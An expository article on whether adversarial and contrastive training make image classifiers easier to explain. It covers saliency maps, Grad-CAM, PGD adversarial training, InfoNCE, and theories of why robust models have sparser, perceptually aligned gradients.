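# Adversarial and contrastive training as ways to make deep learning models more explainable

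## What the two kinds of training are and how an explanation is tested

Adversarial training and contrastive training are two ways to train a deep neural network. In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make it err. In contrastive training, it learns to give similar internal representations to matched inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, and dissimilar ones to unmatched inputs. Researchers developed adversarial training mainly to defend against deliberate attacks, and contrastive training mainly to learn from data without labels. They have since also become interested in both because a network trained in one of these ways may be easier to explain, meaning that a person can find out which parts of an input led to an output, or what the units inside the network respond to. Whether it is easier to explain depends on what counts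 as a good explanation, and the tests for that are open to dispute. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### A classifier and two saliency maps

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number for each class it knows. A photograph of a dog sitting with a cat, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, ran through a network named VGG-16, will serve as the example here. The image passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. The output of a layer in the middle is a hidden representation, written $h$. The final layer turns its input into one unbounded score per class, the logit $S_c$ for class $c$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

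$$p_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

VGG-16 assigns this photograph a probability of 0.40 for "boxer", the dog's breed, and a smaller one for "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues then made an adversarial example, a copy of the photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice. The network assigns the copy a probability of more than 0.9999 for "airliner" and about $10^{-20}$ for "boxer".

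A saliency map scores each part of the image by how much it mattered to the output. The simplest is the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived from the linear case. If the logit were a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit:

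$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value. The map for "boxer" therefore has the same resolution as the image and is brightest where a tiny change to a pixel would change the boxer logit most. They used logits because the probability of a class can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. This also matters for explanations that compare two classes.

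Sensitivity to a tiny change is a narrow measure of importance. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) shows how it fails for the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on $x$. On real networks the maps are also noisy, with bright specks on pixels that look irrelevant.

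Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed, avoids single pixels and works on a late convolutional layer. The output of such a layer is a stack of coarse grids, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. In VGG-16 the last of these grids measure 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to every cell of grid $A^k$ and averages it over the $Z$ cells, which gives one weight per grid. It then adds up the grids by weight and discards negative totals:

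$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is a smooth patch that covers the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat". Pixel-level gradient maps show finer detail, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that they look nearly the same for different classes.

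On the adversarial copy, the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covers the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues counted this as a strength of the method, but it is also a reason for caution. The map shows where the evidence for "boxer" lies but not how weak it was, so anyone who saw only the map would think the network had classified the picture as a dog.

### Adversarial training

The standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, where the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If "boxer" is the correct label, the loss on the original photograph is $-\ln 0.40$, or 0.92, and on the adversarial copy it is about 46. Adversarial training minimises the second sort of number:

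$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Inside the brackets, an attacker chooses the alteration $\delta$ that most increases the model's loss on image $x$ with label $y$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. Training, outside the brackets, adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low. Mądry and colleagues measured the size of an alteration by its largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

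Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and return to step 2.

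In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ on a scale of 0 to 255 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel of value 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and every step points upward, it goes to 127 and then to 129, which step 4 of the procedure cuts back to 128. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image. The search starts again for the next batch, so the method takes a lot of computation.

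To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different alterations with very similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare and much worse alteration that every run missed. The weight update relies on Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation whose conditions the networks do not strictly meet, but in practice the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

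Adversarial training makes a model more robust, but only partly, and it can lower accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network that reached 95.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10 after ordinary training reached 87.3 per cent after adversarial training, and 45.8 per cent against a 20-step PGD attack. On handwritten digits, an easier task, an adversarially trained network kept 89.3 per cent accuracy under the hardest attack tested. Small networks sometimes learned nothing from adversarial training and gave every image the same label.

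The objective has no term for explanations. It constrains the network's output near each training image, but not which evidence the network uses. A robust network may therefore still rely on background or other irrelevant cues, as *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The link to saliency maps is indirect. PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, while an input-gradient saliency map shows the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels.

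### Contrastive training

A contrastive loss compares an input, called the anchor, with a matching input (the positive) and others that don't match (the negatives). *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced a version called InfoNCE, which trains the model to pick out the anchor's positive from among all the candidates. The paper also showed that lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the information that the anchor and the positive share.

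The form most common today comes from SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built for unlabelled images. They gave the loss another name, but later papers usually call it InfoNCE too, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes. Write $s_+$ for the cosine similarity between the anchor's vector and the positive's, which runs from −1 to 1, and $s_j$ for the similarity to negative $j$. Then

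$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau)+\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose the anchor is a crop of the dog-and-cat photograph, the positive is another crop of it in different colours, and the three negatives come from pictures of a wolf, a lorry and a beach. The positive's similarity to the anchor is 0.8, and the negatives' similarities are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. With $\tau = 0.5$, dividing by $\tau$ and taking exponentials gives 4.95 for the positive and 1.49, 1.00 and 0.67 for the negatives. The unrounded values sum to 8.12, so the positive's share is 0.61 and the loss is $-\ln 0.61 \approx 0.49$. If all four candidates had equal shares, the loss would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

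The derivatives of this loss show how strongly training raises the similarity to the positive (0.78) and lowers the similarities to the wolf (0.37), the lorry (0.25) and the beach (0.17). Training lowers the similarity to the wolf most strongly because the wolf is the negative most easily confused with the anchor. At $\tau = 0.1$ the same four similarities give a loss of only 0.003, so the network would have almost nothing left to learn from them.

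SimCLR makes its positives by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and takes its negatives from the rest of the batch, which gives 16,382 negatives per pair at the largest batch size. A small extra network turns the hidden representation $h$ into a shorter vector $z$, and the loss compares the $z$ vectors. After training, the experimenter discards the extra network and keeps $h$. Because the network has no logits at this stage, getting the class scores that Grad-CAM needs means freezing the network and training a linear classifier on $h$ with labelled images. This classifier reached 76.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, matching an ordinary supervised ResNet-50.

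What the network learns depends on how the experimenter makes the pairs. If the experimenter only crops the images, two crops of the same photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so the network can match them by colour without representing anything about dogs or cats. Chen and colleagues conjectured that this was why colour distortion helped so much. This also matters for explanation, because a contrastive loss favours any property that distinguishes matching pairs from non-matching ones, whether or not a person would name it. If the images are labelled, experimenters can instead treat all images of one class as positives for each other.

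### Features and sparse autoencoders

Saliency maps highlight parts of the input, while another kind of explanation describes the hidden representation $h$ in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as striped fur, that the network represents by a single unit or by a direction in $h$. Single units are often hard to interpret because a network can store more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so one unit may respond to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these features. It turns $h$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1)$, and reconstructs $h$ from it as $\hat h = W_2 f + b_2$. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$, where the second term pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. For the dog-and-cat photograph, ideally only a few of the thousands of entries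 would be active, perhaps one for striped fur and one for a blunt muzzle. Researchers name an entry by looking at the images that activate it most, and call it monosemantic if it responds to only one recognisable property. These names are guesses, and $\hat h$ never equals $h$ exactly, so the list omits some of the information the network uses.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and three tests

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that authors often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. A text generator that learns to imitate human explanations may produce highly plausible ones that have no connection with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the hypothetical example of a judge who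 consults a program that predicts reoffending, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse for the defendant than none. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

People cannot tell whether a map is faithful just by looking at it. They would have to know how the network reached its output, and if they knew that, they would not need the map. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests.

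**Pixel flipping**, or deletion, checks a map against the model's behaviour. The experimenter removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and records the class score after each removal. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the resulting curve by the area under it. A small area means that the score fell sharply early on, so the map had found pixels the model needed. If blanking the brightest tenth of the boxer map left the probability near 0.40, the map would be a poor guide. In a related check, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images, measured how much each mask changed the score, and compared the results with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified input gradient, so even the Grad-CAM maps agreed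 only loosely with the masking results.

The weakness of such tests is that a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. The curve therefore depends on how the network reacts to damaged images as well as on the map. Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a network that handles damaged images better may score better without having more faithful maps. Adversarial training changes how a network reacts to these images, so comparing robust and ordinary networks with such tests is risky.

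**Comparison with human annotation** needs images on which people have marked the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the marked object. Other measures calculate how much of the highlighted area lies inside the outline. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent, against 60.30 for an earlier method, in a version of the pointing game that also rewarded a method for rejecting classes absent from the picture.

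All this assumes that the model uses the object, but a model can rely on other features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They would have failed a comparison with an annotation of coats and stethoscopes, yet they revealed that the network was relying on gender cues. After the experimenters balanced the training pictures, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to judge faithfulness at all.

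In **forward simulation**, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output without access to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed it in 2017 as a way to turn an explanation into a decision to compare with the model's. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar test with 43 online workers, who looked at a map and named which of two objects in a picture it depicted. They were right in 61.23 per cent of cases when the map combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and in 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone.

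People bring their own knowledge to this task. If a map only traced the dog's outline, most of them would answer "boxer", whatever the network had used. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme case for text, in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text had played no part in its output.

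## Why adversarial training makes input gradients cleaner

Adversarial training removes much of the noise from the input gradients of image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they highlighted parts of the object that a person would also notice. Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that a robust network must ignore small changes to pixels, as people do, so the features it still uses should be closer to the ones people use.

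This reasoning leaves the mechanism open, and the observation behind it was made by eye. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about the human alignment of robust models rest mostly on visualisations. Such claims concern how plausible the maps look to people, and separate tests are needed to determine whether the cleaner maps are also more faithful to the model.

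### Gradients that draw the object

Researchers usually call this effect perceptually aligned gradients. One way to check for it is to start from any image and repeatedly change its pixels along the gradient that raises the score of a chosen class. The image begins to look like that class if the network was adversarially trained, but only becomes grainy with an ordinary network.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether the effect depends on adversarial training in particular. They turned to randomized smoothing, a different way to make a classifier robust, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input:

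$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

Their network was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, and they estimated each gradient from 20 noise samples. The altered images took on recognisable features of the target class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, a synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. Training with more noise (a larger $\sigma$) makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, and the procedure then tended to produce one whole object instead of scattered parts.

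A network can therefore have clean gradients without training on adversarial examples. In a smoothed network, however, some of the cleaning comes directly from averaging over noisy copies of the image. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so specks that differ between copies cancel out. An adversarially trained network does not average this way when it classifies an image, so its clean gradients need another explanation.

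### A linear classifier under attack

The simplest explanation comes from a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. It computes the weighted sum $w^\top x$ and predicts the sign. The margin $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the prediction is right, and a larger margin means a clearer decision. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving every input the full distance against its weight, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$. The margin then becomes

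$$y\,w^\top(x+\delta) = y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The saliency map of a linear classifier is its input gradient, which equals the weight vector $w$. The attacker's gain is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the saliency map, $\|w\|_1$, which is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose one input has a weight of 2 and a hundred others have a weight of 0.05 each. The $\ell_1$ norm is $2 + 100\times 0.05 = 7$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the margin falls by 0.7, with 0.2 from the strong input and 0.5 from the weak ones. On the saliency map, the weak inputs appear as a hundred faint specks around one bright spot.

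Whether the weak inputs are worth keeping depends on how much they add to the margin when there is no attack. Suppose that, after multiplying by the label, the strong input averages 1 and each weak input averages 0.03. Together, the weak inputs add $100\times 0.05\times 0.03 = 0.15$. The last column of the table is for a different kind of budget, explained below.

| Inputs used | Average margin, no attack | Worst case, $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.1 | Worst case, $\ell_2$ budget 1 |
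|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 2.15 | 1.45 | 0.09 |
| Strong only | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.00 |

Ordinary training keeps the weak inputs, because 2.15 is better than 2.00. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget does better without them. Each unit of positive weight on a weak input contributes 0.03 on average but lets the attacker gain 0.1, so training tends to shrink a positive weight whenever $\varepsilon$ is larger than the input's strength.

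Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved a version of this rule for one-layer models. They showed that adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak inputs on average, at a rate proportional to the amount by which $\varepsilon$ exceeds their strength. The result holds for common losses and for groups of inputs that are independent of the others once the label is known. The proof covers the expected change in a single training step, because the final weights are much harder to analyse.

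The rule resembles $\ell_1$ regularisation, an older technique that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. Adversarial training instead puts the penalty inside the loss function, so the loss on an example has the form $g(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w^\top x)$ for an increasing function $g$. With the usual logistic loss, $g$ is nearly flat for examples whose margin $y\,w^\top x$ is well above $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so those examples have little effect on the weights. Most of the effect comes from examples that an attack could cause the model to misclassify.

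Discarding weak inputs can reduce accuracy on unaltered data, as Tsipras and colleagues showed with an artificial data set. One input agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, and many others are almost pure noise with a slight lean towards the label. If there are 10,000 of these weak inputs, each with a lean of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average predicts the label more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.06 can turn every lean from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the accuracy of the average to below 1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack. In this setting, any classifier that is at least 99 per cent accurate on unaltered data has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent.

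The weak inputs in this example carry real information, so an ordinary classifier is right to use them. A speckled saliency map from that classifier may accurately show a decision based on thousands of such inputs. Adversarial training gives a cleaner map because it produces a model that uses fewer of them, so the robust model's map doesn't show how the ordinary model made its decisions.

Chalasani and colleagues also measured the effect in deep networks, using two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. Integrated Gradients averages the input gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. On handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), convolutional networks trained with a suitable $\ell_\infty$ budget gave much sparser attributions than ordinary ones, with little or no loss of accuracy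 on unaltered images. $\ell_1$ regularisation of the weights did almost as well as adversarial training for one-layer models, but much worse for deep networks. Sparse weights go with sparse attributions in a one-layer model, but a deep network has many weights between a pixel and the output, and making them sparse does not make the gradient sparse, so the penalty has to act on the gradient itself.

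### Why the norm of the budget matters

The $\ell_1$ norm appeared in the linear case because the attacker had an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits the change to each input separately. For any other way of measuring the alteration, the attacker's gain is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w^\top\delta$$

The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, while the $\ell_2$ norm, ordinary straight-line length, is its own dual. An attacker who can only make a perturbation of limited $\ell_2$ length puts most of it on the inputs with large weights.

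In the example, $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{2^2 + 100\times 0.05^2} \approx 2.06$, compared with 2 for the strong input alone. For a fair comparison, we use an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, about the length of the $\ell_\infty$ attack ($0.1\times\sqrt{101}$). Including the hundred weak inputs now lets the attack reduce the margin by only 0.06 more, which is less than the 0.15 they add, so training keeps them.

The derivative of the $\ell_1$ norm has the same magnitude for every nonzero weight, so an $\ell_1$ penalty pushes small weights as hard as large ones and can drive them to zero. The derivative of the $\ell_2$ norm is $w_i/\|w\|_2$, so its push weakens as the weight shrinks. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget should therefore make gradients smaller without making them much sparser.

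A deep network is approximately linear close to any one image, which carries the argument over to small budgets:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

To a first-order approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the dual norm of the input gradient at each training image. This approximation ignores the network's curvature and does not show which function the network learns.

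### The limit theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, addressed this gap for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, the output $f(x)$ lies between them, and the loss is the distance $|f(x)-y|$. If an image with label 0 has an output of 0.2 and the attacker can raise it to 0.5, the adversarial loss of 0.5 is the ordinary loss of 0.2 plus the attacker's gain of 0.3. Adding up these gains over the data and dividing by the attack budget $\varepsilon$ gives what they call a nonlocal total variation, a measure of how much the function rises and falls within reach of the data. The adversarial training loss is therefore exactly the ordinary training loss plus $\varepsilon$ times this measure. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the gain per unit of budget approaches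 the dual norm of the gradient.

The theorem covers a sequence of training problems in which the number of images $n$ and the number of hidden units grow without limit while the budget $\varepsilon_n$ goes to zero. The objective also includes weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, whose strength $\lambda_n$ shrinks at the same rate as the budget, so that $\lambda_n/\varepsilon_n$ approaches a positive number $\alpha$. One permitted choice is $n$ hidden units and $\varepsilon_n = \lambda_n = n^{-1/3}$. Lunk and colleagues proved that some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function with the lowest achievable loss on the whole population, and that among all such functions the limit minimises

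$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the images. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest amount of weight decay that any network of this type, however wide, needs to represent $f$. For a linear function with an $\ell_\infty$ budget the expression becomes $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, a combination that statisticians already use to get sparse models.

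According to this result, when several functions fit the data equally well, adversarial training with a tiny budget selects one with small gradients. Lunk and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane, where labels inside a central square are assigned by coin flip, so any decision boundary through the square is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a wiggly boundary that followed random variation in the sample. Training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks produced a short boundary that ran mostly parallel to the axes, so the gradient across it depended on one coordinate at a time. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the boundary was also short but ran diagonally.

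The theorem's assumptions differ from practice. It requires a single hidden layer, two classes, a vanishing perturbation budget and a data distribution with positive density everywhere in the region of possible inputs. Its starting identity fails for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, so with that loss the objective is similar but not identical to the standard method of Mądry and colleagues. The two gave similar results in experiments with cross-entropy. The theorem also cannot fully explain the effects of adversarial training at the usual budgets, because that training reduces accuracy and a tie-breaker would not.

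The measurements on larger networks agree with the prediction. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a larger $\ell_\infty$ budget went with a smaller average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient and a larger share of gradient values close to zero. Small budgets already had this effect while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Counting values below a fixed threshold is weak evidence by itself, because shrinking the whole gradient also moves values below the threshold. Lunk and colleagues therefore used Hoyer sparsity too, which does not depend on the gradient's overall size:

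$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

Gradient sparsity is measured on a scale from 0, when all entries have the same magnitude, to 1, when only one is nonzero. In two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships, sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 after training with the total variation objective. On CIFAR10, adversarial training with $\ell_2$ attacks left sparsity about the same or slightly lower, as expected from the dual-norm argument.

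These gradients are sparser, but their sparsity values of 0.20 and 0.22 are still far from 1, and on ImageNet very few gradient values were exactly zero. The gradients for wrong classes also became cleaner. For a photograph of a hummingbird, the adversarially trained networks gave structured maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" as well, so a clean map does not show that its class is present in the image.

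### When the gradient resembles the image

Sparsity does not explain why the remaining gradient should look like the object. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, took up resemblance directly. They defined the alignment of a map with its image as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|_2}$$

where $S$ is the score of the predicted class. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the constant in the limit theorem.) Alignment equals the length of the image vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient, so it is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image.

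They measured robustness as the $\ell_2$ distance from the image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier $\mathrm{sgn}(w^\top x)$, this distance is $|w^\top x|/\|w\|_2$, which is also the alignment. For a two-pixel image $x = (3, 4)$, the distance is 3 with weights $(1, 0)$ and 5 with weights $(3, 4)$, which match the image. No boundary through the origin can be farther than 5 from this image. A linear classifier is therefore more robust at $x$ exactly when its gradient is more closely aligned with $x$.

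The equality also holds for some nonlinear networks. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (the constants added in each layer), doubling the input doubles every score, and a theorem of Euler's then gives $S(x) = x^\top\nabla S(x)$. For multiple classes, Etmann and colleagues used the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the closest competing class. They estimated the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear around $x$, and this estimate equals the alignment of $x$ with the gradient of the score difference.

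In a network with biases, the score difference at $x$ has the form $x^\top g + \beta$, where $g$ is its gradient and $\beta$ is the contribution of the biases. The equality weakens to

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|x^\top g|}{\|g\|_2} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|_2}$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the estimated distance. A robust network must still have a large right-hand side, but the bias term may now supply part of it. An ordinary saliency map loosens the link further, because it shows the gradient of one class score, which may point in a different direction from the gradient of the difference.

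To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on MNIST and ImageNet. Instead of using adversarial training, they penalized the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the loss gradient, a technique called double backpropagation. On ImageNet, the more robust networks had a higher median alignment throughout. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness and then levelled off.

The results were weaker for individual images. Robustness and alignment were closely correlated across the images of MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. A map that closely resembles its photograph is therefore not evidence that the network is robust at that photograph. Etmann and colleagues traced the difference to nonlinearity. The linear part made up about 40 per cent of the typical score difference in the least robust ImageNet network and almost all of it in the most robust one,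 so the penalty seems to have made these networks more linear as well as more robust. On MNIST the linear part dominated at first, then fell below half at about the level of robustness where alignment stopped rising.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how good an explanation is. A gradient that copied the whole photograph, including the background, would have the highest possible alignment. The black areas of an MNIST digit add nothing to the product $x^\top\nabla S$, even where the network relies on the absence of a stroke. Alignment also changes if the experimenter shifts or rescales the pixel values. Etmann and colleagues themselves warned against equating alignment with interpretability.

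### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed a different mechanism, based on where images lie in the space of all possible pixel values. Almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface called the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph of a dog, such as turning its head slightly, stay on the manifold and produce another realistic image, but most lead off it into static. If the gradient has a large component that points off the manifold, the saliency map looks like noise.

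For small random noise $u$ of variance $\sigma^2$, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x)^\top u$, and the average of the square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. For noise restricted to directions off the manifold, it is $\sigma^2\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$, where $\nabla^{\text{off}}f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. The ratio is

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \approx \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

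The left side measures how sensitive the model is to off-manifold noise, and the right side measures how much of the gradient points off the manifold. A model is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

Robust training treats all directions alike, but Srinivas and colleagues argued that the classification loss leads it to favour robustness off the manifold. A network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell a dog from a cat, so reducing that sensitivity raises the loss. Training images never vary in the off-manifold directions, so the network can become less sensitive there without raising the loss. The argument is based on one form of robust training, a penalty on the squared gradient, and they acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof for networks.

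They also distinguished the part of an image that is related to the label (the signal) from the part that is independent of it (the distractor). If dogs and cats appear equally often on grass, the grass is a distractor. They proved that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that gives the true probability of each class, is confined to the signal, and they conjectured that gradients look right to people exactly when they are confined in this way. In data sets with many varied classes, almost any background gives some hint about the label, so the whole image is signal and even an ideal classifier's gradient would not single out the object.

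Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which directions lie along the manifold. To measure how natural a gradient looked, they used LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual similarity, to compare it with the score from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable for its class, $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$.

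The results fell into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** With little or no robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** With more robust training, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. The gradients resembled the diffusion model's score most closely in this range. The name refers to the ideal, or Bayes-optimal, classifier.
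- **Excessive robustness.** With still more, the networks also lost sensitivity along the manifold. Accuracy fell steeply, and the gradients became less natural again.

A gradient that resembles a diffusion model's score probably lies along the data manifold, but it need not be confined to the signal, because the score covers the whole picture, including the background. The evidence that gradients depend more on the signal than on a distractor comes from a smaller test, in which Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as the distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

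### Whether the two accounts conflict

Lunk and colleagues attribute clean gradients to the dual norm, while Srinivas and colleagues attribute them to the shape of the data. In both accounts, robust training penalises the gradient, and the classification loss preserves only the parts that help fit the data. The weak inputs in the linear example illustrate the dual-norm account, because they improve the fit too little to offset the penalty. Off-manifold directions are the extreme case, because they don't improve the fit at all.

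The dual-norm argument predicts sparse gradients, and only for $\ell_\infty$ budgets, while the manifold argument predicts that several kinds of robust training make gradients resemble natural images. With $\ell_2$ attacks, Lunk and colleagues found no gain in sparsity, but Srinivas and colleagues found gradients that looked much more natural. Sparsity is therefore not what makes a gradient look natural, and a network may have either property without the other.

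The limit theorem and the manifold account make incompatible assumptions, so the mathematics of one does not strictly apply in the setting of the other. The theorem requires a positive density of data throughout the input region, while the manifold account assumes that all the data lie on a thin surface within it.

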